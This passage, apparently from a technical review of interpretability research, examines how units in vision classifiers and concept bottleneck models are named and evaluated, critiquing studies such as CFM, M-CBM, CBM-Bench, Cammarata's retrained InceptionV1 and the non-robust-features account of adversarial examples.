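The vocabulary is much larger than the earlier one of 20,000 words. It adds two-word phrases and frequent words from web captions, and words and expressions that people rated for concreteness in psychological studies. Wittenmayer and colleagues dropped the most abstract of the rated words because concrete ones are easier to picture. To avoid favoring nouns, they placed each candidate in several sentence patterns, such as "a photo of someone ..." for verbs.

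### Accuracy beside the linear probe and earlier bottlenecks

Wittenmayer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CFM's units for ImageNet and for Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Their comparison also includes CDM, a bottleneck that learns which concepts from a CLIP-scored list to switch on for each image. All the models in the table use the same version of CLIP except SALF-CBM, which uses a ResNet-50.

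| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | Shows where concepts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on CLIP | 80.2% | 55.1% | No concepts |
| Label-free model | 75.4% | 50.6% | No |
| LaBo | 78.9% | not reported | No |
| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | No |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | No |
| SALF-CBM | 76.3% | 49.4% | Yes |
| CFM | 78.9% | 55.4% | Yes |

CFM scores 1.3 percentage points below the probe on ImageNet and 0.3 above it on Places365. CFM can outperform the probe because its classifier receives each unit's highest and average activation over the patches, whereas the probe receives a single vector for the image. With a larger and newer vision-language model, CFM reached 86.2% on ImageNet and the probe reached 87.6%.

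The classifier's input is less sparse than the description of the units suggests. When the researchers look for parents in the hierarchy, they count a unit as active only above a threshold that imitates the selection of 12 units per patch. They drop this threshold for classification, to match the other bottlenecks, so weak activations that don't count towards the hierarchy can still affect the predicted class.

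### What the naming tests can show

In the user study, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers evaluated each of 908 units. Another 92 questions used images and regions from random units. In one task, workers saw the five images that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and rated how consistent the concept was. They rated more than half of the units as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

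Wittenmayer and colleagues used the random questions to catch careless workers, excluding anyone who gave any of these questions a score above 3 out of 5. This probably improved the quality of the answers, but it means the remaining scores for random images can't be used to measure how readily ordinary people see a theme where there is none.

A second task used different questions with the same kind of material and asked for a label of one or two words. A language model then measured how similar in meaning each label was to CFM's name for the unit. The labels were much more similar to these names than to names drawn at random from CFM's other units (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

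Random names are a very weak baseline. If a unit responds to leashes and CFM names it "dog", a worker who sees five dogs on leashes may well write "dog" too. Even if the worker writes "leash", "dog" is much closer to it than a random name like "vineyard". The tiny p-value shows that the names are better than chance over many units, not that a typical name is right. Comparing each name with close alternatives, such as "leash" and "collar", would be a harder test.

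The worker and CFM can also make the same mistake. CFM names a unit using CLIP, which learned from people's captions, and the worker describes five of the unit's strongest images in the same kind of words. If a unit responds to curly texture and all five images show poodles, both may give the name "poodle", even though the unit also responds to woollen rugs. The highlighted regions reduce this risk when the unit is responding to something elsewhere in the picture, such as the grass, but not when texture, shape and colour occupy the same patches.

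Another test used photographs of everyday scenes that nobody had selected for a particular unit. GPT-5-mini judged whether each model's ten highest-ranked concepts were present. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than random names from its own list. The gain was 20.4 points for Discover-then-Name and 26.2 for an earlier Matryoshka model. This is better evidence, because a name that fits only the top images would fail on many ordinary ones. However, GPT-5-mini only had to decide whether there was "anything in the image that looks like the concept". It did not see which patches had activated the unit, so "dog" would count as correct for the leash unit whenever a dog was in the picture.

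Comparisons with hand-labelled object parts, such as an animal's head, show that single units match human categories only loosely. Choosing the best-matching unit separately for each image gave an average overlap (IoU) of 44.3%, but using the same unit for all images gave 15.3%. The 15.3% was higher than the scores of the two other models in the comparison that locate concepts, but it is still low if the aim is to find a single unit that represents heads.

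Evidence for the hierarchy is also mixed. Most workers found parent and child closely related. GPT-5.5 then checked 1,000 pairs and found both concepts consistent in 727. It identified a clear parent and child in 376 of those, and its direction matched CFM's in 300. Wittenmayer and colleagues report 79.8% accuracy, which is correct for the 376 pairs but excludes the other 351 pairs of consistent concepts, where GPT-5.5 identified no clear parent.

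A press release about the work, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), refers to "clearly defined concepts". The researchers are more cautious and list several kinds of naming failure. Some names are near misses, such as "accessory fruit". Some describe a thing that merely accompanies the concept. Others come from gaps in the language. When a unit responds to a shape or texture that has no common word, it gets the name of an object with a similar shape, and one such unit was named "pigs knuckles". A larger vocabulary can't fix this, because there is no word to add.

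### Training new units to fit the names

Discover-then-Name and CFM keep the units that the autoencoder found and attach names to them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use the autoencoder only to get ideas for concepts and then train a new set of units. In their words, "a concept name is only a hypothesis" about what a unit does. Their model, M-CBM, starts from an ordinary trained classifier, which need not have anything to do with CLIP:

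1. **Extraction.** A sparse autoencoder splits the classifier's own features into units, and the researchers discard those that are almost never active.
2. **Naming.** GPT-4.1 sees ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second set are chosen to look similar to the first. GPT-4.1 then describes the concept and may not use class names.
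3. **Annotation.** GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activated the unit.
4. **Second training.** A new layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's features, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the new units.

The second training can reduce mismatches between a unit and its name. Suppose the autoencoder's unit responds to both orange breasts and orange flowers, and GPT-4.1 names it "orange breast". In Discover-then-Name, the unit would keep responding to flowers under that name. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 should mark pictures with orange flowers and no orange breast as "absent", and training then lowers the new unit's value for those pictures.

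It does so only where the labels reveal the mismatch. GPT-4.1 labels images chosen from those that activate the unit most strongly, so the labels may miss weaker responses to something else. It also sees the unit's top 25 images while labelling, so it could label whatever those images share instead of what the name describes.

The drawback is that the new units no longer describe the original classifier. If that classifier used orange flowers to recognise a species, the original unit contained a clue to this, which the second training removes. M-CBM's explanations apply to M-CBM itself, because it decides through its new units. Someone who used them to audit the original model would be relying on an imitation, with the weakness that Rudin described.

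To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit the number of concepts behind each class score. They multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is three. Unlike a count of non-zero weights, this measure allows a class to use many concepts overall as long as each image needs only a few. The table gives accuracy at an average count of five.

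| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, no limit | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Discover-then-Name's accuracy falls much further here than we would expect from its near tie with the linear probe, so it needs to combine many units to reach high accuracy. Part of its disadvantage on birds and skin lesions comes from using CLIP, since the other two models build on networks trained specifically for those images.

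De Santis and colleagues also repeated the training with random words as concepts. On the bird images, M-CBM did better with real concepts than with random words when explanations used three to five concepts. With ten or more, random words did about as well, which is a sign of leakage. The test also confirmed the earlier worry about VLG-CBM, which searches a photograph only for concepts listed for that photograph's class. With random words, VLG-CBM matched the original classifier using only one or two concepts per decision.

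M-CBM's new units agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's labels on test images. On the bird images, the units gave a higher value to a picture labelled "present" than to one labelled "absent" 90% of the time, and 79% of the time for the worst tenth of concepts. The researchers note that this shows the labels are consistent enough to learn, but doesn't show that they are correct. Some concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted how the highlighting had changed the skin around the mole.

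### Rebuilding an image from words

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) describes PCBM-ReD, which also discards the autoencoder's units after naming them. A language model that accepts images describes the images that activate each unit most strongly, and a second language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. The second model then scores the candidates, and the researchers drop those that are hard to see, describe the background or don't help to tell classes apart. An algorithm picks from the rest the phrases whose CLIP text vectors best rebuild the images' vectors. PCBM-ReD approximates each image's vector as a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors, discards the remainder and classifies the image from the sum.

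Its accuracy averaged 87.0% over eleven datasets, against 87.4% for a linear probe. The weights are harder to interpret than concept values in an ordinary bottleneck, because a phrase can receive a large weight just for being useful in the sum, even if the image doesn't show what it describes. Dropping the background concepts removes only their names, so the remaining phrases may still reproduce any background information in CLIP's vector.

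The published examples illustrate the problem. For a correctly classified rooster, the top concept was "an animal with a black-tipped tail". For a Tibetan terrier, the same phrase was among the top three, ranked below "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", a strange description of that dog.

In a survey, 39 volunteers rated PCBM-ReD's explanations above those made from a language model's general knowledge of each class. One question was whether the concepts and the prediction were causally related. The volunteers saw only the image, the prediction and the words describing the concepts, so they could judge whether a causal link was plausible but not whether the model used those concepts.

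### Bottlenecks that work without names

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) presents UCBM, a model that leaves its concepts unnamed. UCBM splits a trained classifier's features into concepts, using a method that is related to the sparse autoencoder and allows no negative numbers. A concept's value is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's features. Users see the image crops that best match each concept.

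These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept would affect every decision. UCBM therefore keeps only the highest values for each image and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet it used an average of 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image, while the label-free model used 4,238. UCBM's accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 78.1% for the label-free model and 80.9% for the original network. As the researchers allowed fewer concepts per image, accuracy stayed high with the discovered concepts but fell quickly with random ones. Keeping only the highest values thus limits the leakage that lets a model classify accurately even when its concepts are random words.

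An unnamed concept can still pass a useful test. When Schrodi and colleagues edited the blade out of a photograph of a saw, the value of the concept whose crops showed saw blades fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. In a survey, users strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to the label-free model's. But as with ProtoPNet's patches, users still have to work out what a row of crops has in common. Schrodi and colleagues note that text is quicker to read, and they tried having GPT-4o write the labels. Many were good, but those for abstract concepts and for concepts not centred on an object were often poor, so the researchers corrected them by hand.

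Hand correction is realistic only for a short list. *AnyBottle* needed an average of 145 units over six image datasets. That is few enough for an automated agent to test each proposed name on generated or edited images and for a person to then check the result. If the ordinary classifier that guides the selection relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will too. The method cannot select a concept that the autoencoder never found, even if the ordinary classifier depends on it.

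## Tests of whether units fit their names and images

Naming a unit "crest" implies that it responds to every picture that shows a crest and to no others. *Recall* is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the unit, and *precision* is the share of pictures activating the unit that show the concept. The images that activate a unit most strongly give little information about either measure.

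Suppose a probe set has 10,000 photographs, and 100 of them show a crested bird. A unit is active for 90 of those 100, and more weakly for 810 photographs of spiky leaves and other things without crests. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 90 / 900 = 10%. The crested birds produce the 90 highest activations, so the top 16 images, and even the top 50, all show crested birds. Anyone who names the unit from those images will call it "crest", though nine in ten of the photographs that activate it have no crest.

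Such weak activations can matter to the decision, as Sarkar and colleagues found when they switched off the strong ones.

### How often a named unit responds to other things

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) tested the names given to the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes. An automated search through about two million categories derived from Wikipedia had produced the names. The researchers searched Google Images for each name and counted how many of the pictures activated the unit. They then counted how many pictures of other things activated it at several thresholds, set as percentages of the unit's highest recorded activation.

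| Name | Units that must be active | Pictures of the named thing, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% | Other pictures, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
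| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Unit 43 is active for nearly every picture of a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a road, but also for 85% of the pictures without one. A higher threshold removes most of these false responses but may miss some real central reservations. Requiring several related units to be active at once also reduces false responses. With four units for "skyscraper", they drop from 55% to 13%, while recall drops from 99% to 81%.

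Dalal and colleagues call the share of other pictures that activate a unit its "error margin" and want to show it to users. The 12.4% for "buffet" is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate unit 62 above the 20% threshold. They incorrectly take it to mean that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases when the unit is active above that threshold. For a rare concept, a small error margin can go with very low precision. If 100 photographs in 10,000 show a buffet, 12.4% of the other 9,900 is about 1,225, so even if all 100 buffets activate the unit, "buffet" is wrong for 92% of the pictures that activate it.

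The researchers also checked the margins on 1,050 photographs of scenes, to which online workers had added missing labels. In 72 of 132 comparisons, covering 33 names or combinations at four thresholds, the new photographs produced significantly fewer false responses than the Google pictures. For some names the margin was much too low. The buffet unit exceeded the 20% threshold for 25.8% of the new photographs without a buffet, twice the predicted share. The margins held overall in a final test, but it included only the names that had already passed.

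### Two checks on the scores

Naming methods use many scores for how well a name fits, and some answer only one of the two questions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose two sanity checks for these scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). Both checks alter the concept's labels, which mark the images that show it. The first randomly removes many of the correct labels, and the second randomly adds many wrong ones. Either change makes the labels fit the unit much worse, so a good score should fall.

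The table shows an invented case in which a perfect crest unit is active for exactly the 100 crested birds among 10,000 photographs. INVERT uses AUC as its score, and ties between two images count half.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
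| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall is unaffected by missing labels, so it cannot detect a name that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all birds, the name "crow" gets perfect recall because every crow activates the unit. Precision cannot detect a name that is too broad, so a unit that responds only to crows gets a perfect score under the name "bird". AUC barely changes in the first check because 50 unlabelled crests make little difference among 9,950 photographs.

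Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that many common scores fail at least one of two checks, and they recommend using only scores that pass both. This supports Network Dissection's use of IoU, even if its word list has problems.

It also shows a gap in surveys that ask people whether a name fits a unit's top images. If a unit responds to all dogs but its top ten images happen to be poodles, raters will accept "poodle" and may well accept "animal" too. To reject either name, they would have to see images from the rest of the unit's range.

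### Swapping one attribute for another

For concept bottleneck models trained on human labels, researchers routinely report how often each unit agrees with its label. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that this accuracy hides. They tested six models trained on human labels and five that find their concepts without labels.

One test uses SUB, a set of generated bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. In an invented example, a goldfinch has red wings instead of black ones. The unit for "red wing" should respond, and the unit for "black wing" should not. The table gives the results for the six models with human labels. The last column is 100% minus the published score for detecting that the original attribute is gone.

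| Model | Concept values | Concept accuracy, real photographs | Species accuracy | New attribute reported | Removed attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Graded | 95% | 70% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Concept embedding model | Graded | 96% | 73% | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck | Graded | 72% | 74% | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| Autoregressive | Yes or no | 96% | 72% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
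| Stochastic, amortised | Yes or no | 96% | 73% | 33.9% | 47.9% |
| Stochastic, global | Yes or no | 96% | 73% | 30.7% | 48.9% |

All six models detect the new attribute less than half the time. Fifty percent is not an ideal baseline, though, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a conservative model will usually output "no". The last two columns give a better comparison. Every model reports the removed attribute more often than the new one, whereas a program that ignored the picture and output "yes" at a fixed rate would report both equally often.

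Alshami and colleagues think the models have memorised a list of concepts for each species. A model could recognise the goldfinch from the rest of the bird and then report black wings because goldfinches have them. Saralajew and colleagues' audit of the species-wide labels also suggests this. The artificial pictures may contribute too, and so may the choice of removed attributes, if the models often report those anyway. The minimal bottleneck's 32.9% is very uncertain, since it varied by 18 percentage points between training runs.

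Giving the concepts more weight in training did not solve the problem. Most of the models then reported a larger share of the new attributes, but also more of the removed ones. The units had become more likely to mark an attribute as present, whether or not it was.

A second dataset, PartImageNet, labels only 40 broad parts, such as "quadruped tail" and "car body", for 158 classes. These parts are far from enough to identify the class, since a classifier given the true labels gets it right only about 12% of the time. The three yes-or-no models reached 9% to 10%, while the graded models reached 71% to 75%, though both kinds had a concept accuracy of 98% to 99%. Most of the graded models' class accuracy must therefore come from leakage.

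### Looking for the evidence in the right place

Alshami and colleagues also tested whether a unit relies on the part of the image it is named after. They computed a heat map of the evidence for each concept and measured the share that falls inside the region people had marked. If the map for "wing" contains 10 points of positive evidence and 3 lie on the wing, the score is 0.3.

| Images | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
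|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

The three columns show different ways of making the heat map, and each range covers the six models. Pascal-Part labels 89 parts of objects, many of them tiny. A part covers 5.4% of the picture on average, so a map spread evenly over the picture would score about 0.05. The models score barely higher than that, although five of the six have a concept accuracy of 96% or 97%. On PartImageNet, the average part covers about 7% of the picture, and the models score somewhat higher than an evenly spread map would.

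The best model is harder to identify because the ranking depends on the heat-map method. The rankings by Grad-CAM and input × gradient were practically uncorrelated on the birds (−0.03) and negatively correlated on Pascal-Part (−0.37). Heat maps are themselves post-hoc explanations and can be wrong, but all three methods place much of the evidence outside the marked regions.

The regions highlighted for a concept are at least somewhat consistent from one image to the next. The researchers represented each region with features from DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and compared regions highlighted for the same concept. The average cosine similarity was between 0.46 and 0.52 on the birds and between 0.34 and 0.40 on Pascal-Part. A unit can be consistent and still wrong, because a "tail" unit that always highlighted the whole dog would also produce regions that look alike.

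Another measure, purity, shows whether each concept belongs to one unit. For each human concept, the researchers take the agreement of the best-matching unit and subtract that of the second-best. If the "crest" unit agrees with the crest labels at 0.9 and the "red head" unit agrees with them at 0.8, the purity is 0.1. Yes-or-no models had higher purity than graded ones on all three datasets, and almost no leakage.

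They also deleted concepts one at a time, starting with the most useful for each class. Accuracy on the birds fell quickly in five of the six models, which averaged 7% to 11% over the course of the deletions. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell much more slowly, averaging about 47%. Its explanations are therefore the least suited to being shortened to a few top concepts.

Finally, Alshami and colleagues add three of these measures into an "intervention risk":

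risk = leakage + (1 − share of evidence in the right region) + (1 − purity)

Graded models tend to have a higher risk and better accuracy. The sum weights its three parts equally, which the researchers describe as a default that users can change. The sum is a rough guide, since a doctor correcting one concept may care far more about leakage than about the heat map.

### Why two measures of polysemantic units disagree

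Models that find their own concepts have no labels to compare those concepts with, so the benchmark tests whether each unit responds to one kind of thing or to several. It covers Discover-then-Name, CFM, SALF-CBM, MSAE and D-CBM. MSAE uses a Matryoshka autoencoder, as CFM does, and D-CBM groups similar image segments into clusters.

The language-based measure, concept polysemantic entropy, works as follows:

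1. Take the unit's 15 top-activating images and cut out the regions that the heat map marks.
2. Have a vision-language model describe each cut-out in a short phrase.
3. Merge phrases with the same meaning and compute how evenly the descriptions spread over the remaining ones. The score is near 1 if they spread evenly over many phrases and lower if most share one.

The vision-based measure, the visual polysemanticity score, uses only images. It turns the highlighted regions of the same 15 images into DINOv2 vectors, sorts the vectors into two to six clusters, and measures how well the clusters separate. For one region, let a be the average distance to others in its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The separation is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a unit responds to dogs and violins, a might be 0.2 and b 0.8, which gives a separation of 0.75. The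 unit counts as polysemantic if the average separation exceeds a chosen threshold.

The two measures gave nearly opposite results. All five models were highly polysemantic by the language-based measure, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst. But CFM and MSAE had the fewest polysemantic units by the vision-based measure.

Alshami and colleagues blame the high scores on the language-based measure. One phrase can cover things that look different, words can miss fine visual detail, and the cut-outs depend on the heat map's threshold. The first problem can't explain the high scores, since it makes a unit look more consistent, but the other two could. A unit for a particular curve or texture may have no obvious phrase, and a ragged cut-out may show too little to recognise, so the vision-language model might give a different answer each time. The formula also adds dummy phrases when a unit has very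 few real ones, which keeps the score above zero even if all 15 descriptions agree.

But the vision-based measure can also err in the other direction. Suppose a unit's 15 regions show 15 unrelated things. No clusters form, so a might be 0.70 and b 0.75, which gives a separation of only 0.07. The unit then passes as having one meaning, although nobody could name one. A low score shows only that a unit's images do not split into neat groups, not that they belong together.

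On 5,000 everyday photographs, 38% of D-CBM's units counted as polysemantic at a low threshold, compared with 62% for Discover-then-Name. But the average similarity between a unit's regions was almost the same in both models, at 0.19 and 0.185. MSAE had the highest similarity, 0.35, and 39% of its units were polysemantic. CFM had a similarity of 0.27, and 33% of its units were polysemantic.

To decide between the measures, Alshami and colleagues asked 45 people to judge 60 units from highlighted regions. The people agreed fairly well with one another (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their judgements correlated at 0.51 with the vision-based measure and 0.18 with the language-based one. This favours the vision-based measure, though the researchers caution that they have not shown the difference to be significant. The printed p-values are 0.023 for the larger correlation and 0.002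 for the smaller. On the same set of units, the larger correlation would have the smaller p-value, so the two were probably calculated from different amounts of data.

Two of the benchmark's researchers also worked on CFM, and they partly justify the new measure by its agreement with earlier user studies of the models tested. CFM's features come from CLIP and DINO, which are closely related to the networks the measure uses to compare regions. Replacing DINOv2 with an older DINO or another CLIP model left CFM and MSAE ahead at low thresholds, but the gaps mostly narrowed at higher thresholds.

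Both measures use only top-activating images, so the crest unit from the beginning of this section could get a perfect result even though its 810 other responses were never checked.

### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict how it will respond to a picture they have not seen, whether or not they can name the concept. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They used InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet.

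Participants saw one group of images that strongly activate a unit and another group that activate it very little. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either photographs or *feature visualisations*, artificial pictures that a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation is very high.

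| Examples shown | Several examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 73% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 65% |

Photographs, intended as a simple baseline, outperformed the specialised method. People were also faster and more confident with the photographs. The advantage held in most layers and for both experts and lay people.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then tested whether bigger and better classifiers are easier to interpret. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), they collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither a larger network nor a larger training set helped. The latest models seemed somewhat harder to interpret, which the researchers describe as a possible step backwards.

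In these experiments, a unit is "interpretable" if examples from the two ends of its range let people tell which end new photographs come from. This is a fairly easy test. The crest unit would pass it, because one new photograph would show a crested bird, the other would come from the thousands of pictures that leave the unit inactive, and the spiky leaves would never appear. A unit for dogs and violins could also pass if the examples included both. People did worse when Zimmermann and colleagues chose new photographs with less extreme activations.

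### The retrained InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is also the subject of a recent dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks, and earlier, while at OpenAI, helped find some of the best-known polysemantic units in InceptionV1.

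In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He has since retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size of the model and the training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now "easily interpretable". He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

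Cammarata saw broader concepts in the neurons of the smallest versions of the network. Superposition, the standard explanation of polysemantic units, predicts that these neurons should be the most confusing, because a network combines unrelated concepts when it runs out of units. He concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that a poor architecture had overloaded its last layers while weak tools made them look even worse.

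He also reinterprets the most famous example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to newsroomamerica.com (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. More generally, he thinks neurons grow "offshoots" during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

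Even if this is right, the car-and-cat neuron is still hard to name. "Car" and "cat" would both have poor precision. "V shape" might do better, but only if the neuron also responds to other V shapes, such as V-shaped collars, which would need to be checked. People can usually think of some link between two groups of images after seeing them, and whether the link is real can only be tested on new images. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a related distinction between the observation that a neuron responds to several things and superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Rejecting that explanation would not change the fact that the neuron responds to several things.

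Cammarata's standard for "interpretable" is more lenient than precision and recall, and it also differs from the test with two photographs. He mainly asks whether the things a neuron responds to belong together, and he allows for related offshoots. In a note on his figures for language models, he says that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". In his experience, weak activations tend to add related things, such as other ships and voyages for a neuron that detects the *Titanic*. He considers such shares a rough guide and warns against relying on any single score.

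This makes his result hard to compare with the earlier experiments. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 92% of the time on the original InceptionV1, whose last layer Cammarata describes as almost unreadable. Their test was not limited to that layer, but the results probably differ mainly because it is easier to pass. The finding on scale is a more serious challenge to his result. If ordinary architectural improvements make neurons readable, newer classifiers should have done better than GoogLeNet in the study of nine models, and they did not. Running the two-photograph test on the retrained network, with weaker activations included, would help settle this.

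Other researchers have objected mostly to the broader claim, which extends to language models. The summary of the *MIT Technology Review* report gives three responses:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
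- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture of interpretability.

Nanda also thinks that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). A neuron can be readable in that its strongest inputs have an obvious theme, while its part in the network's decisions remains unknown. Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's working people can explain, and the 99% is about how many neurons have a recognisable theme, so both can be reasonable. None of the three objections refutes the result on InceptionV1 itself.

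Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He has since said that some readers took it too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tests descriptions of neurons in several ways, including detection, simulation and the creation of new inputs. These tests are stricter than asking whether the top examples share a theme, because a description has to predict something. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that neurons chosen partly for what activates them detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

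Combinations of units remain difficult to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if all these neurons had accurate names, a person would have to read far more names to follow a single prediction of the largest model than of the smallest.

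## Features that classifiers use and people cannot easily see

Many of the misnamed units described so far detected something that people can see, such as stripes or vertical rails. A classifier may also rely on properties that nobody notices. The argument that this undermines the names of units has four steps:

1. Training rewards any feature that helps to predict the class, whether or not people can perceive it.
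2. Some predictive features are hard for people to perceive.
3. People and word lists name units with words for what people perceive.
4. So some units get wrong names, and some features that decide the answer get no name at all.

The three premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. Training must also find the hard-to-perceive features as well as reward their use, and the classifier must rely on them enough to meaningfully affect its predictions.

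A unit can sometimes be named even when people cannot see the feature it detects. If every photograph comes with a record of the patient's sex, for example, a program can compare the unit's activations with the records and name the unit "male", even if no doctor can tell the sex from the photograph. The name then identifies which patients' photographs activate the unit, but not what in the photographs activates it.

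### Three ways for a name to fail

Several different problems can produce a wrong name, and they call for different remedies.

- The language may have no word for the concept. CFM's unit for a shape without a common name became "pigs knuckles". A longer word list would not help, but a new word might.
- The word may exist but be missing from the list, as when a unit for stripes gets the name "zebra". Adding the word solves this, provided somebody thinks of it.
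- The viewer may see a familiar object and stop looking. The ProtoPNet patch with red webbed feet looked like a patch about webbed feet, but the prototype responded mainly to the colour. "Red" is a common word, so neither a longer list nor a new word would have helped. Somebody had to change the image and measure the response.

Features that people can't perceive make the last problem worse, because looking longer does not reveal them. In the JPEG compression experiment with ProtoPNet, viewers would have seen two matching birds' heads, while the network relied partly on invisible traces of the compression.

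### Learning from patterns too faint to see

The researchers in that experiment planted the traces themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for imperceptible patterns that ordinary photographs already contain. They started from *adversarial examples*, images that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

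Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the class. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

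average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8, and the allowed changes can lower it by at most 0.3. It stays positive, at 0.5 or above, so it is robust. Another feature has an average of 0.6, but the changes can lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, so it is useful but *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not include these changes, so it favors the first feature only because its average is higher. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

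To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a deer, and pick a different class, such as "ship".
2. Adjust the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained classifier answers "ship". People still see a deer.
3. Label the photograph "ship" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on such photographs only, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

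The new class was chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, for example that the new class for every deer is "ship". The table gives accuracy on normal test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

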